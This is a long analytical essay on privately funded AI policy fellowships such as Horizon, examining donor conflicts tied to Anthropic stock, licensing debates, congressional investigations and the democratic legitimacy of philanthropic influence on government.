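| Moskovitz's leadership of Asana, in which Altman had led an investment | He is chairman but no longer chief executive, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety* |
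| RAND's president on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board | He left at the end of 2023 |

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, told Politico that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. That addresses only part of the concern, because a director of Anthropic has duties to the company even if he owns none of it, and Muehlhauser was also deciding which AI policy work to fund. His two jobs were probably the hardest of the 2023 ties to defend.

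Levine also denied that the ties amounted to a conflict, saying it was "misguided" to think that the group, its funders or its grantees were after money. That is a claim about motive, but Open Philanthropy's own staff policy defines conflicts more broadly, to include perceived as well as actual ones. One of its examples is a team member whose spouse is an executive at an organisation that receives a grant. The usual remedies are to tell whoever approves the grant, bring in an independent reviewer, or have the person step aside. The example doesn't quite fit Karnofsky, because Anthropic was an investment of Moskovitz's and not a grantee. But Open Philanthropy also asks its staff to declare friendships with grantees, so it is unsurprising that outsiders ask about his marriage.

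### Does it help to give the profits away?

Moskovitz promised in 2023 that any return on his Anthropic shares would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". He and his wife later gave up the shares so that they would not personally profit from selling them, according to a New York Times report quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026). The Washington Examiner put the stake's reported value at roughly $500 million, less than 3% of the $19 billion fortune that Politico credited to Moskovitz in 2023. By the time Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, the shares would have been worth billions.

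The transfer is good evidence that Moskovitz wasn't motivated by personal profit. It doesn't remove every financial interest, because a philanthropist who thinks his grants save lives also wants a bigger budget for them, and may want that more than money for himself. It is unknown whether the nonprofit that now holds the shares pays for AI policy work. The Examiner calls it "his charity", but Levine declined to tell the Times which organisation it is, though naming it would easily settle the question.

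A newer and larger tie, independent of Moskovitz, is through Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values the pledge at $112 billion at the listing price. Before the listing, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions* had put it at $37.8 billion. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, writes that Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, is a favourite of Anthropic's executives and should become one of the two main channels for the new money. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and didn't have the same personal stakes as the companies.

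Berger is right that nobody at Coefficient Giving has to get rich from this, but the sums are far larger than its present budget. Anthropic's market value was $1.5 trillion at the listing price and later fell towards $1 trillion. A fall to $1 trillion would take about $37 billion off the co-founders' pledge, more than eighteen times what Coefficient Giving expects to give away in 2026. Nobody knows how much of the pledge will reach Coefficient Giving, but a rule that hurt Anthropic's share price could shrink the future budget of the people who pay for AI policy fellowships. TNW, a technology news site, made the broader point that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly relies on the fortunes of the companies under scrutiny.

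Some effective altruists share this worry. One argued online that a movement whose friends hold so much Anthropic stock might treat the company leniently, be harder on OpenAI, or favour Anthropic in its policy proposals.

One way to test the donors' motives is to see whether they support slowing down AI development, which they should favor if they are sincere but which would probably cost Anthropic's shareholders money. On the day of the listing, Moskovitz said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. That fits a sincere aim, though he had less money to lose from a slowdown once he had given up the shares. However, a commenter on the Politico article passed on an activist's claim that many effective altruist institutions wouldn't fund public campaigns for a pause in AI development because they feared losing influence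 with the companies. If that was true, the bias came from wanting to keep access to the companies, and giving away shares doesn't remove it.

The company and the movement have also drifted apart. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the run-up to the listing. One of them, Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". People who believe that are unlikely to write rules as a favour to Anthropic. But the split is recent, so we can't infer much from it about 2023, when the two sides still considered each other allies.

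### How strict should the rule be?

Tim Stretton, who directed work on congressional oversight at the watchdog POGO, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. He said they also shouldn't draft laws or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers could conceivably gain. He said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", which he considered a conflict of interest.

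These are two rules, and the first is much stricter. It would stop a cancer charity from paying for a fellow who works on cancer research, even if nobody at the charity could profit from the result. It would also rule out nearly every AI fellowship with a philanthropic sponsor, because people seldom pay for expertise on a subject they have no opinions about. Someone could defend the rule by arguing that public offices should pay their own experts. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, said he hoped for that too, and looked forward to a day when such fellowships "are no longer necessary".

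Stretton's rule about gain is easier to accept, and it could have applied to Horizon in 2023 because of Moskovitz's shares. Stretton's description of the fellows as the industry's staff is less accurate. One fellow had come straight from OpenAI, but Horizon paid the fellows, and its main known backer was a foundation whose founders had a stake in one AI company. Whether the rule applied depends on whether that company would have gained from the laws in question.

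### Who gains from licensing?

Critics worried most about Senators Blumenthal and Hawley's plan to license the developers of advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could meet the conditions, so licensing "concentrates existing monopolies". Levine replied that rules on the most advanced models create costs "specifically for companies that already have vast resources". Start-ups building less dangerous systems would avoid those costs and so gain an advantage.

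Both arguments are sound, but they are about different companies. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that complying with a licence costs $50 million a year, and that only developers of the most powerful models need one.

| Company | Yearly revenue | Cost of licence | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | $5 billion | $50 million | 1% |
| Challenger about to build a model as powerful as the leader's | $200 million | $50 million | 25% |
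| Start-up that builds small, specialised models | $10 million | None | 0% |

Levine is right about the small start-up, which pays nothing while the leader pays $50 million, but Raji is right about the challenger, which pays the same $50 million out of revenue 25 times smaller. Challengers matter more to the question of monopoly because they are the firms that could take the leader's customers. A licensing office could also refuse a license to a challenger that can afford the cost.

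Levine's argument would get weaker if a law defined advanced AI by a fixed amount of computing power, because cheaper chips would bring more small companies under the law every year. Congress could avoid this by setting a threshold that rose with the technology. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the licensing plan by RAND's Jeff Alstott, which was partly meant to limit the spread of advanced systems. Limiting their spread would protect whoever already had a licence, though there may be excellent safety reasons to do it.

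The companies' own positions don't show who would gain from licensing. Altman asked Congress for it, which suggests that OpenAI at least expected to cope with it. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed the idea in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Moskovitz owned shares in Anthropic, while OpenAI had received only a grant from his foundation. This weakens the case that the donors backed licensing to make money, though Clark may have misjudged what was good for Anthropic.

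Congress never passed the plan, so later events offer only indirect evidence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models partly because he thought it could burden the state's AI companies. Newsom evidently expected the burden to fall on big developers, as Levine had. But that bill did not create a licensing scheme like Blumenthal's, and a rule that burdens the leading companies can still burden those trying to catch up more.

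The Washington Examiner has since made the same charge about chip controls. Ben Buchanan, who came to the White House from a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded, helped to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such controls. The company may well benefit if Chinese rivals have fewer chips. But this shows only that Buchanan and Anthropic agreed on a policy that many senators wanted for their own reasons.

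### Do future risks crowd out present harms?

Raji called the network's concerns "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She feared that lawmakers who thought mainly about extinction would neglect biased systems, misinformation, copyright and privacy, or choose the wrong remedies for these problems. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped to write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, described the talk of cataclysm as "speculative science fiction" and wanted to know how likely such a catastrophe was. An opinion article in Scientific American similarly argued that AI companies' research reports point regulators towards imaginary scenarios.

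The standard reply is that people can worry about both catastrophic risks and AI's other effects. A RAND spokesperson told Politico that analysts can and should study both. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the two are connected, because decisions about a technology now can limit people's later choices.

Venkatasubramanian answered that Congress pays attention to technology so rarely that "we get one shot", after which it moves on. It is harder for a Senate committee to find another week than for a university to hire another researcher. So the question is what happens to legislators' time and effort, and the available research addresses that only indirectly.

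The best experiments are about the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online surveys conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, other groups saw items about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated different risks.

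Reading about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not reliably make them less worried about bias, misinformation or job losses, which they consistently rated as more likely than catastrophe. In the second survey, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of the usual standard of significance after a correction for the study's many comparisons, and it did not appear in the larger third survey.

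These results are good evidence against a simple version of the charge, in which fear of one risk reduces fear of another. They can't show what happens in an office where two aides handle forty issues. Survey participants could rate every risk highly without giving anything up, but a senator who spends the autumn on licensing has less time for a privacy bill.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) compare the distraction argument with what politicians did. According to the argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, lets companies steer it towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. These effects then draw attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of this. President Biden's executive order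 covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as catastrophe, and Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes while vetoing the one on catastrophic risk. They concede that some distraction is possible, for instance where a measure that reduces bias would do nothing about extinction.

One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but the examples are easy to check. A more serious weakness is that the examples show only that politicians did something about present harms, not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

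The programmes mostly place people in Washington, so state governments offer a comparison. *Regulating AI* (2026) counts the risks named in reports by state committees on AI. Misinformation came up in 44% of the reports and overreliance on AI in 27%, while unlikely but severe dangers got significantly less attention than they do in academic work on how people use computers. So concern about catastrophe doesn't dominate everywhere. Britain is a better example for the critics, because the House of Lords committee thought the government's view of AI safety had become too narrow during 2023.

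There is at least some sign that the warnings had an effect in Congress. Senator Mitt Romney said in September 2023 that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Nobody seems to have asked whether he cared any less about privacy afterwards.

Raji's better argument may be about resources. That same month the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen, the Algorithmic Justice League and other groups held a briefing on Capitol Hill about AI and civil rights, and Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji thought this loose alliance was at a great disadvantage against a network that was richer, better organised and more uniform in its views. That could be true even if no legislator was ever distracted, because having people in the office every day would give the network more access than the alliance could get from a briefing. Levine said that Open Philanthropy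 also funded many AI policy groups that didn't particularly share its worries about catastrophe. That eases the concern a little, but Open Philanthropy still chose which of its critics to fund.

### Does Horizon hide the donor?

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide their links to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies. He asked readers to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobby, using "some ostensibly arm's-length foundation" to fund foreign policy experts in congressional offices. Venkatasubramanian compared the network to the one built by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, which had also placed people around Washington.

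Skaggs's comparison is persuasive about disclosure, because most voters would want to know if a lobby was paying a senator's adviser on the Middle East, however good the adviser was. It is less persuasive about purpose, because a lobby wants particular votes, whereas Horizon takes no policy positions, and Zwetsloot told Politico that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". But Open Philanthropy did have priorities, and in its 2022 selection document it asked for people who shared them, so the programme falls somewhere between a lobby and a neutral training scheme.

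There is little evidence that anyone set out to deceive. Open Philanthropy had announced the fellowship under its own name and published the first grant. Horizon listed its fellows on its website, which is how Politico identified many of them. Levine said Horizon's founders worked as consultants until they had a legal entity of their own, which is an ordinary way to start a charity. Having several funders is also better for a programme's independence than having one.

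But the arrangement made the money harder to follow, whatever the intention. If Open Philanthropy had kept paying fellows itself, a Senate disclosure form could have listed it as the sponsor. Once Horizon paid them, the form needed to list only Horizon. Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also fund congressional fellows. That is a fair answer to the suggestion that Horizon is unusual, but it doesn't make the funding behind any of the three easier to trace.

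Zwetsloot's strongest defence is that Horizon now operates independently of Open Philanthropy. It would be more convincing if he had told Politico what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. A charity takes a greater risk by annoying a donor who provides nine-tenths of its income than one who provides a tenth. Horizon could publish the percentage without revealing anything about its fellows.

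## How have Congress and the White House responded?

In December 2023 a bipartisan group in the House questioned how a federal agency was choosing outside groups to research AI safety. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, sent letters in 2024 about outside influence on AI policy, and in some he asked who was paying people on loan to agencies. Almost no answers are public. The White House has changed its attitude more than Congress has. President Biden's administration hired people from institutions that longtermist donors had funded, while President Trump's administration has attacked effective altruism by name. The placement programmes have carried on so far, though the harshest attacks came less than three months ago.

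### The House Science Committee's letter

On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under Biden's executive order, NIST had to set up a new AI Safety Institute, and it planned to pay outside groups for some of the research.

The members objected to how NIST was choosing the groups. A spokesperson for the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, said NIST staff had told the committee on 2 November that they intended to fund two organisations, apparently with no competition or public notice. NIST did not mention the plan at a public meeting on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. The members also doubted the quality of the field, writing that its findings were often "self-referential" and that researchers disagreed about basic definitions.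 They asked NIST to brief their staff on how it would award the money.

The lawmakers' letter did not name either organisation, except in a footnote that cited RAND's report on AI and biosecurity as an example of research without academic peer review. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023) linked the letter to a planned award, citing two anonymous sources, an AI researcher and a policy professional at a large technology company. Lucas's spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny the link. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* covered the same letter without mentioning RAND.

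Politico's sources also said the committee was worried about RAND's money from Open Philanthropy. That may be true, but the members' written complaint would have applied equally to a grantee with no wealthy donor. The committee had taken a Horizon fellow by that autumn, yet its leaders still criticised work by another group that Open Philanthropy funded.

In response, NIST told Politico that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had not made any decisions. If Lucas's office described the November conversation correctly, NIST had backed down. None of Cruz's later inquiries is known to have achieved as much. It isn't clear whether RAND ever received an award.

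### Paul Christiano and the AI Safety Institute

In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST scientists were threatening to resign if Paul Christiano got a senior post at the institute. Christiano had led a team at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. According to VentureBeat's sources, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had chosen him herself, and staff feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would damage the institute's objectivity.

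The evidence for a revolt is weak. VentureBeat cited at least two sources with "direct knowledge of the situation", but it didn't name them, describe them as NIST employees, or report how many people had threatened to leave. A month later, Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* still described the opposition as rumour and cited the same two sources.

Divyansh Kaushik, of the Federation of American Scientists, defended the choice of Christiano. Biden had ordered the institute to work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and Kaushik thought Christiano "extremely qualified" for that. But he also sympathised with the scientists, whose agency had always measured things carefully and now had to evaluate "hypothetical risks". He said Raimondo should reconsider if the best of them quit.

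Raimondo went ahead with Christiano's appointment in April. *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announces expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute Leadership Team* credits him with pioneering a basic method for training AI models on human feedback, and with starting the testing project that became part of METR. These are strong technical qualifications, but they don't answer the objection that he might give too much weight to one kind of risk. An institute could address that objection by publishing its tests so that scientists with other views could check them.

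Christiano took a non-political job at the agency rather than a fellowship, so the concern about private salaries didn't apply to him. The dispute was about whether a person's beliefs should count against him.

### Who did the work on Biden's order?

On 1 July 2024, Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Democratic-controlled Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department. In the FTC letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he asked for a list of everyone working there through an IPA assignment or a similar scheme, with each person's title, office and AI work, and a copy of each written agreement. He also asked how many people the FTC had hired for AI work since October 2023, and how many existing staff now did such work. He gave the agencies two weeks to reply.

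Biden's order contained more than 100 tasks. In April the White House had announced that agencies had finished every task due within 180 days, although they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. Cruz asked who had done the work and suggested it was fellows paid from outside the government.

Ordinary civil servants could have done it, a possibility that two of Cruz's four questions allowed for. The FTC was also an unlikely place to find people rushing to meet deadlines, since the order encouraged independent agencies like the FTC to help but set them no deadlines, as Cruz acknowledged in a footnote.

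His evidence about the fellows came almost entirely from the press.

| Cruz's claim | His source | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Critics fear that fellows serve their funders | Politico, October 2023 | Critics did say so, but nobody has shown a fellow doing it |
| Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, funded staff in the White House science office | Politico, 2022 | Concerns a different donor |
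| Moskovitz pays "his fellows" at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce departments | New York Post, March 2024 | Horizon has placed people in the White House and both departments, but it pays them and has other donors |
| Agencies need not report assignments to the government's personnel office | GAO, 2022 | Well supported |

Sen. Cruz concluded from the examples of Schmidt and Moskovitz that "large AI technology companies" were shaping policy from the inside. The Senate Commerce Committee put the same conclusion in a headline, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*.

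But Schmidt had left Google, and Cruz cited nothing to suggest that Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, was acting for it. To support his conclusion, Cruz needed to show either that a company had supplied the money or that a donor was pursuing a company's interests. The Act doesn't let ordinary companies lend staff, so a company would have had to go through a nonprofit. The second possibility was more serious because Moskovitz then owned shares in Anthropic, but Cruz didn't mention them. Even if he had, one man's stake in one company would not have been enough to support a claim about "companies".

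Cruz also listed two officials with industry backgrounds, Christiano and Tantum Collins of the National Security Council, who had spent five years at Google DeepMind. Cruz offered no evidence that either man's former employer was still paying him, though a former employer can shape how someone thinks. He also mistakenly called Christiano the institute's head, when its director was Elizabeth Kelly.

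Cruz wrote that the Act lets agencies obtain talent "at no cost", but the GAO study he cited found that agencies usually repay most or all of the salary.

Cruz's request was still reasonable, because nobody in Washington has a central list of these assignments and the agencies already held the agreements he asked for. But the FTC had ignored an earlier enquiry from his staff, and as a member of the minority he could not issue subpoenas. No reply from any of the four agencies appears to be public.

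Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* suggested that a long investigation might follow if Republicans won the Senate that November. They did, and Cruz became chairman in January 2025, but he doesn't seem to have published any findings. By then President Trump had revoked the order, and anyone still on assignment was working for a Republican administration. Cruz may have lost interest.

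### RAND, censorship and foreign agents

On 13 September 2024 Cruz wrote to Jason Matheny, RAND's president, asking for a detailed account of RAND's part in drafting Biden's order. He wanted the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on it, everyone RAND had since hired from the federal government, and everyone at RAND whose work another organisation had paid for since January 2021. He also asked for a list of federal grants and contracts on AI or misinformation, and invited whistleblowers to email his office. The Senate Commerce Committee also published the letter.

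Most of Cruz's argument was about speech. The Department of Homeland Security had paid RAND to study misinformation, and RAND researchers had suggested that the government set basic requirements for content moderation by AI platforms. Cruz combined this with Vice President Harris's very broad definition of AI risk and concluded that the order's safety rules would let officials decide what Americans could see. But studying misinformation does not involve removing posts, and the part of the order that RAND had worked on was mainly about testing and reporting on the most powerful models.

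Cruz's complaint is also hard to reconcile with the one from the left. He feared that the network would police misinformation too eagerly, while Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher, feared that it would make lawmakers neglect misinformation by focusing them on extinction. RAND employs enough people to work on both issues, but it is difficult to attribute both alleged effects to one longtermist donor.

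Cruz described Open Philanthropy as "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. That is false, because its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, and it had itself made a grant to OpenAI. Cruz gave RAND a deadline of 27 September, and RAND doesn't appear to have published a reply.

That November, Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether GovAI, the British-based think tank that runs fellowships in Washington, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* reproduces much of his letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland. The law applies to anyone who tries to influence American policy on behalf of a "foreign principal", such as a foreign government or organisation. The person must be acting at the principal's request or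 under its control, or the principal must be paying for a large part of the work.

Cruz had plenty of evidence that GovAI tried to influence policy. Its staff had met policymakers in Washington, sent comments to agencies and spoken at a Senate forum, and NIST had cited its research several times in draft guidance on the misuse of AI models. He had much less evidence about who was directing it. He pointed to research collaborations with the British AI Safety Institute, a conference the two were co-hosting in San Francisco, and GovAI's mostly foreign directors, but an organisation can work with a government without taking orders from it.

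He also seems to have confused the principal with the agent. He argued that GovAI was a foreign principal and should therefore register, but the law requires the principal's agent to register. The argument works better if the British organisation is the principal and its small American branch is the agent. That reading is defensible, but it could also cover many foreign universities and charities with a representative in Washington.

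Garland had about two months left in office. The Justice Department does not appear to have made any decision public. GovAI is still recruiting fellows for Washington in 2027.

### From paperwork to slogans

Under Trump the criticism came from inside the White House and became much broader. In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires who had spent $1 billion. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict rules or a halt. Weiss-Blatt named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor, with others including Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

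The total may well be about right, but it covers efforts to study the danger as well as publicise it, so it isn't the amount spent on persuading the public. Sacks cited polling as proof that the money had worked. In it, 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the comparison is close to useless as evidence of the donors' effect.

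Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential as well as "unprecedented risks", and that it supported nonpartisan work on both. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the fears the billionaires talk about. That answer was good in 2025 but is weaker now, since a recent Politico poll found that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But by then the heads of the leading AI companies were issuing warnings themselves, so it is hard to attribute that concern to donors.

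Other critics give different totals. In May 2026, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that the Bull Moose Project, an "America First" group, had estimated $5.9 billion over six years, including spending on left-of-centre politics. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* gives $1.25 billion for six grantmakers in 2025 alone. None of these figures measures spending on placement. The $30.1 million in grants listed for Horizon from 2022 to 2024 is about 0.5 per cent of the $5.9 billion estimate.

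Sacks's account also conflicts with Cruz's. Cruz accused the donors of serving the big AI companies, while Sacks accused them of turning the public against AI. Both could be true if the leading companies wanted rules that would hurt their rivals more than themselves, but it would be odd for those companies to seek such rules by frightening their own customers.

In September 2026, after several leaders of AI companies had called for slower development, the administration made effective altruism its main target. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that in the opening days the Department of War posted its slogan about Americanism, Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, and Trump called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump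 administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reports that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, accused the movement of trying to "strong arm" the military. Nolan and Forlini interpret this as an attempt to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation.

An internal White House memo accused the effective altruism movement of "putting shrimp over families". Singer, who helped to launch the movement, responded in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026) by citing the $1.4 billion that GiveWell has directed to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. This is a fair defence of effective altruists as donors to charity, but has no bearing on whether some of them should pay for people in government.

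Cruz had asked questions that an agency or think tank could answer, but the Pentagon's officials didn't request documents or identify any payment, so a placement programme had little to rebut. Horizon doesn't feature in these attacks, though it has placed fellows in the Defense Department.

### What did the programmes change?

The most visible change is in their language. It began before any of these letters, so Congress can't have caused the earliest changes, though press attention may have. Compact reports that Open Philanthropy dropped the word "longtermist" from its call for fellows three months before the collapse of FTX, which disgraced Bankman-Fried and led many effective altruists to stop using the movement's name. Horizon, too, had stopped asking for shared priorities before the House Science Committee wrote to NIST. When the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* appeared on effective altruism's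 website, its description covered expertise, training and public service, in terms any professional society could have used.

It is unclear whether Horizon switched from Good Ventures in 2023 to donor-advised funds in 2024 to make its donors less visible after Politico's investigation. Most of its 2022 money had also come through a donor-advised fund, before the controversy started. Horizon told the Washington Examiner in 2025 that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum, but outsiders can't check this.

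Horizon works with more conservatives than its critics might expect. By November 2025 it had placed more fellows with Republicans in Congress than with Democrats, and the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, had also taken fellows. These placements may not be a response to criticism. Two of the four senators whose fellows Politico wrote about in 2023 were Republicans, and Republicans have controlled both chambers since January 2025, which gives them more jobs to offer.

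Some critics treat Republican hires as further evidence against the network. The Bull Moose Project said of the wider movement that it recruits enough Republicans "to claim bipartisanship" while its donors and agenda remain Democratic. It was writing about lobbyists, but the argument would apply as easily to fellows, and it would count against Horizon whether or not it placed Republicans. A better test would be whether Republican offices chose their own fellows and kept some of them on. Horizon's matching process lets offices choose, but there is no published breakdown by party of how many fellows were kept on.

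Horizon still had access to agencies in the summer of 2026, when it was recruiting for federal placements, but the Pentagon's campaign came later. The 2027 fellows will look for hosts in April and May, and their search will provide the first real evidence of whether agencies have become reluctant to host them. No fellow is publicly known to have lost a post over the label.

### Naming the funder, or keeping the door open

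A programme with longtermist funding has to decide how prominently to disclose it. Disclosure lets congressional and White House offices, as well as voters, consider the funder when they judge a fellow's advice. But under an administration that treats effective altruism as an enemy, it could also lose the fellow an interview. Keeping quiet protects access but makes the next accusation more believable. In 2024 the New York Post ran a headline about the effective altruism movement "Secretly Placing Followers" in the White House. The story would have been much weaker if every fellow's biography had named the funder.

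Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme places 30 people a year. If it names its main donor everywhere, it loses three placements a year because hosts turn its fellows away. If it says little about the donor, it loses 15 placements in a year when a newspaper presents the donor as a secret, and none otherwise. Saying little loses fewer placements on average only if the chance of such a story is below 20% a year.

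Horizon's chance of hostile coverage has been far higher than that, since it received such coverage in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The coverage doesn't seem to have hurt it much, because its 2026 class was its largest yet. The invented figure of 15 lost placements is therefore probably too high for those years. It might be about right for an agency under Hegseth, where naming the donor would also lose more than three placements. Both naming the donor and staying quiet have become riskier for placements.

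The choice is easier if a programme discloses its funding and selection criteria but leaves its fellows' beliefs private. Some risk remains, since a hostile official could treat the donor's name as proof of a fellow's opinions. The fellow would then suffer for the programme's disclosure, which is a reason to tell applicants about the funding before they accept a place.

### A Democratic Congress from January 2027

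Democrats will take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027 and gain the power to subpoena. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers say they will investigate. The statements from late November are about the chipmaker Nvidia. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, promised a "wide-ranging investigation" of the company and the Commerce Department. Elizabeth Warren wanted answers about Nvidia's compliance with export controls, and Andy Kim wanted two cabinet secretaries to testify under oath. None of the three mentioned privately paid fellows.

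Democrats have also complained about investigations of nonprofits in general. In *Silenced, Sidelined and Under Threat* (2026), Democrats on the House Administration Committee object to "baseless and ideologically driven congressional investigations" that use up charities' limited resources. A Democratic inquiry into Horizon therefore seems unlikely, although parties tend to dislike investigations more when they are in the minority.

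If Democrats pursue Nvidia as they have promised, their committees will need people who understand chips and export controls, and some of Horizon's 2027 fellows will be looking for that kind of work. A Democratic chair could also send the questions Cruz asked in July 2024 to Trump's agencies, which use the same Act to borrow AI experts, and could compel them to answer.

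## Is this a legitimate way to influence a democratic government?

Placing privately paid fellows in government offices is legal, and nobody has shown that any of Horizon's fellows acted improperly, but the practice could still be illegitimate. An influence on government is legitimate, roughly, if citizens who dislike the result still have good reason to accept how officials reached it. Most people who vote for the losing side accept an election on those terms. It is harder to say whether citizens should accept an AI law that a donor's money helped to shape, even if the law is good.

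### Wealth and unequal access

Rob Reich, a political theorist, argues in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* that large-scale philanthropy is a form of power. A company that sells bad products loses customers and a politician who passes bad laws may lose an election, but a foundation faces neither check. Its grantees rarely criticise it because they hope for another grant. The objection goes back at least to Louis Brandeis, the future Supreme Court justice, who testified that the Rockefeller Foundation was "inconsistent with our democratic aspirations".

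Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint*, a reply to Reich, calls this idea of accountability too formal. Nobody elects federal judges, yet informal pressures still affect what they decide. Horizon faces such pressures too, because it needs willing hosts and has had years of hostile press coverage. But informal pressure works best for people who can get a journalist or a senator to take up their complaint, so it does little for political equality.

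Taxpayers also bear some of the cost of philanthropy, so the public helps pay for a fellow whose subject the donor chose. In Reich's example, which uses 2017 tax rates, a $1,000 donation costs a donor earning $300,000 a year only $610, because the deduction saves $390 in tax. The same gift costs someone on a median income $850. At the richer donor's rate, a $200,000 placement would cost the Treasury $78,000, though the figure may well be lower because the law limits how much a donor can deduct in a year.

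Some critics think the donors are selfish. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, writes that Silicon Valley's elite took up effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist, has an objection that doesn't depend on the donors' motives. In an interview with the Prindle Institute for Ethics, *Emma Saunders-Hastings* (2022), she accepts that many donors mean well and that their gifts can save lives, but she worries that the gifts can also give rich people control over matters that citizens should decide together. *Plutocratic Philanthropy* (2018) applies this argument to donors who bypass formal political institutions.

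Saunders-Hastings gives the example of the Gates Foundation, which offered to help states apply for federal education money if they could show they shared its priorities for school reform. Nobody took a bribe, and the officials presumably wanted more money for their schools. But a rich couple had influenced education policy in a way that other parents could not.

Horizon's offer to a Senate office is milder, because the office doesn't have to adopt any policy to get a fellow. But the donors control which subjects get extra staff, which is a choice about public priorities that voters didn't make.

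Reich thinks foundations are useful to a democracy when they try out risky ideas that politicians would avoid, then let the public decide whether to take over the successful ones. In his phrase, a foundation's project "auditions" for public funding. For example, Andrew Carnegie paid to build more than 1,500 public libraries between 1911 and 1917, usually on condition that the town contribute 10% of the cost each year. The towns later took on the full expense.

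By this standard, a placement programme is defensible as an experiment. It has had some success, since the Senate Commerce Committee hired one fellow and about a quarter of TechCongress's fellows became congressional staff. However, unlike a library, which could not influence whether the town kept paying for it, a fellow who works for a legislator can help persuade the legislator that the fellow's subject deserves more staff, and so affect how the experiment is judged.

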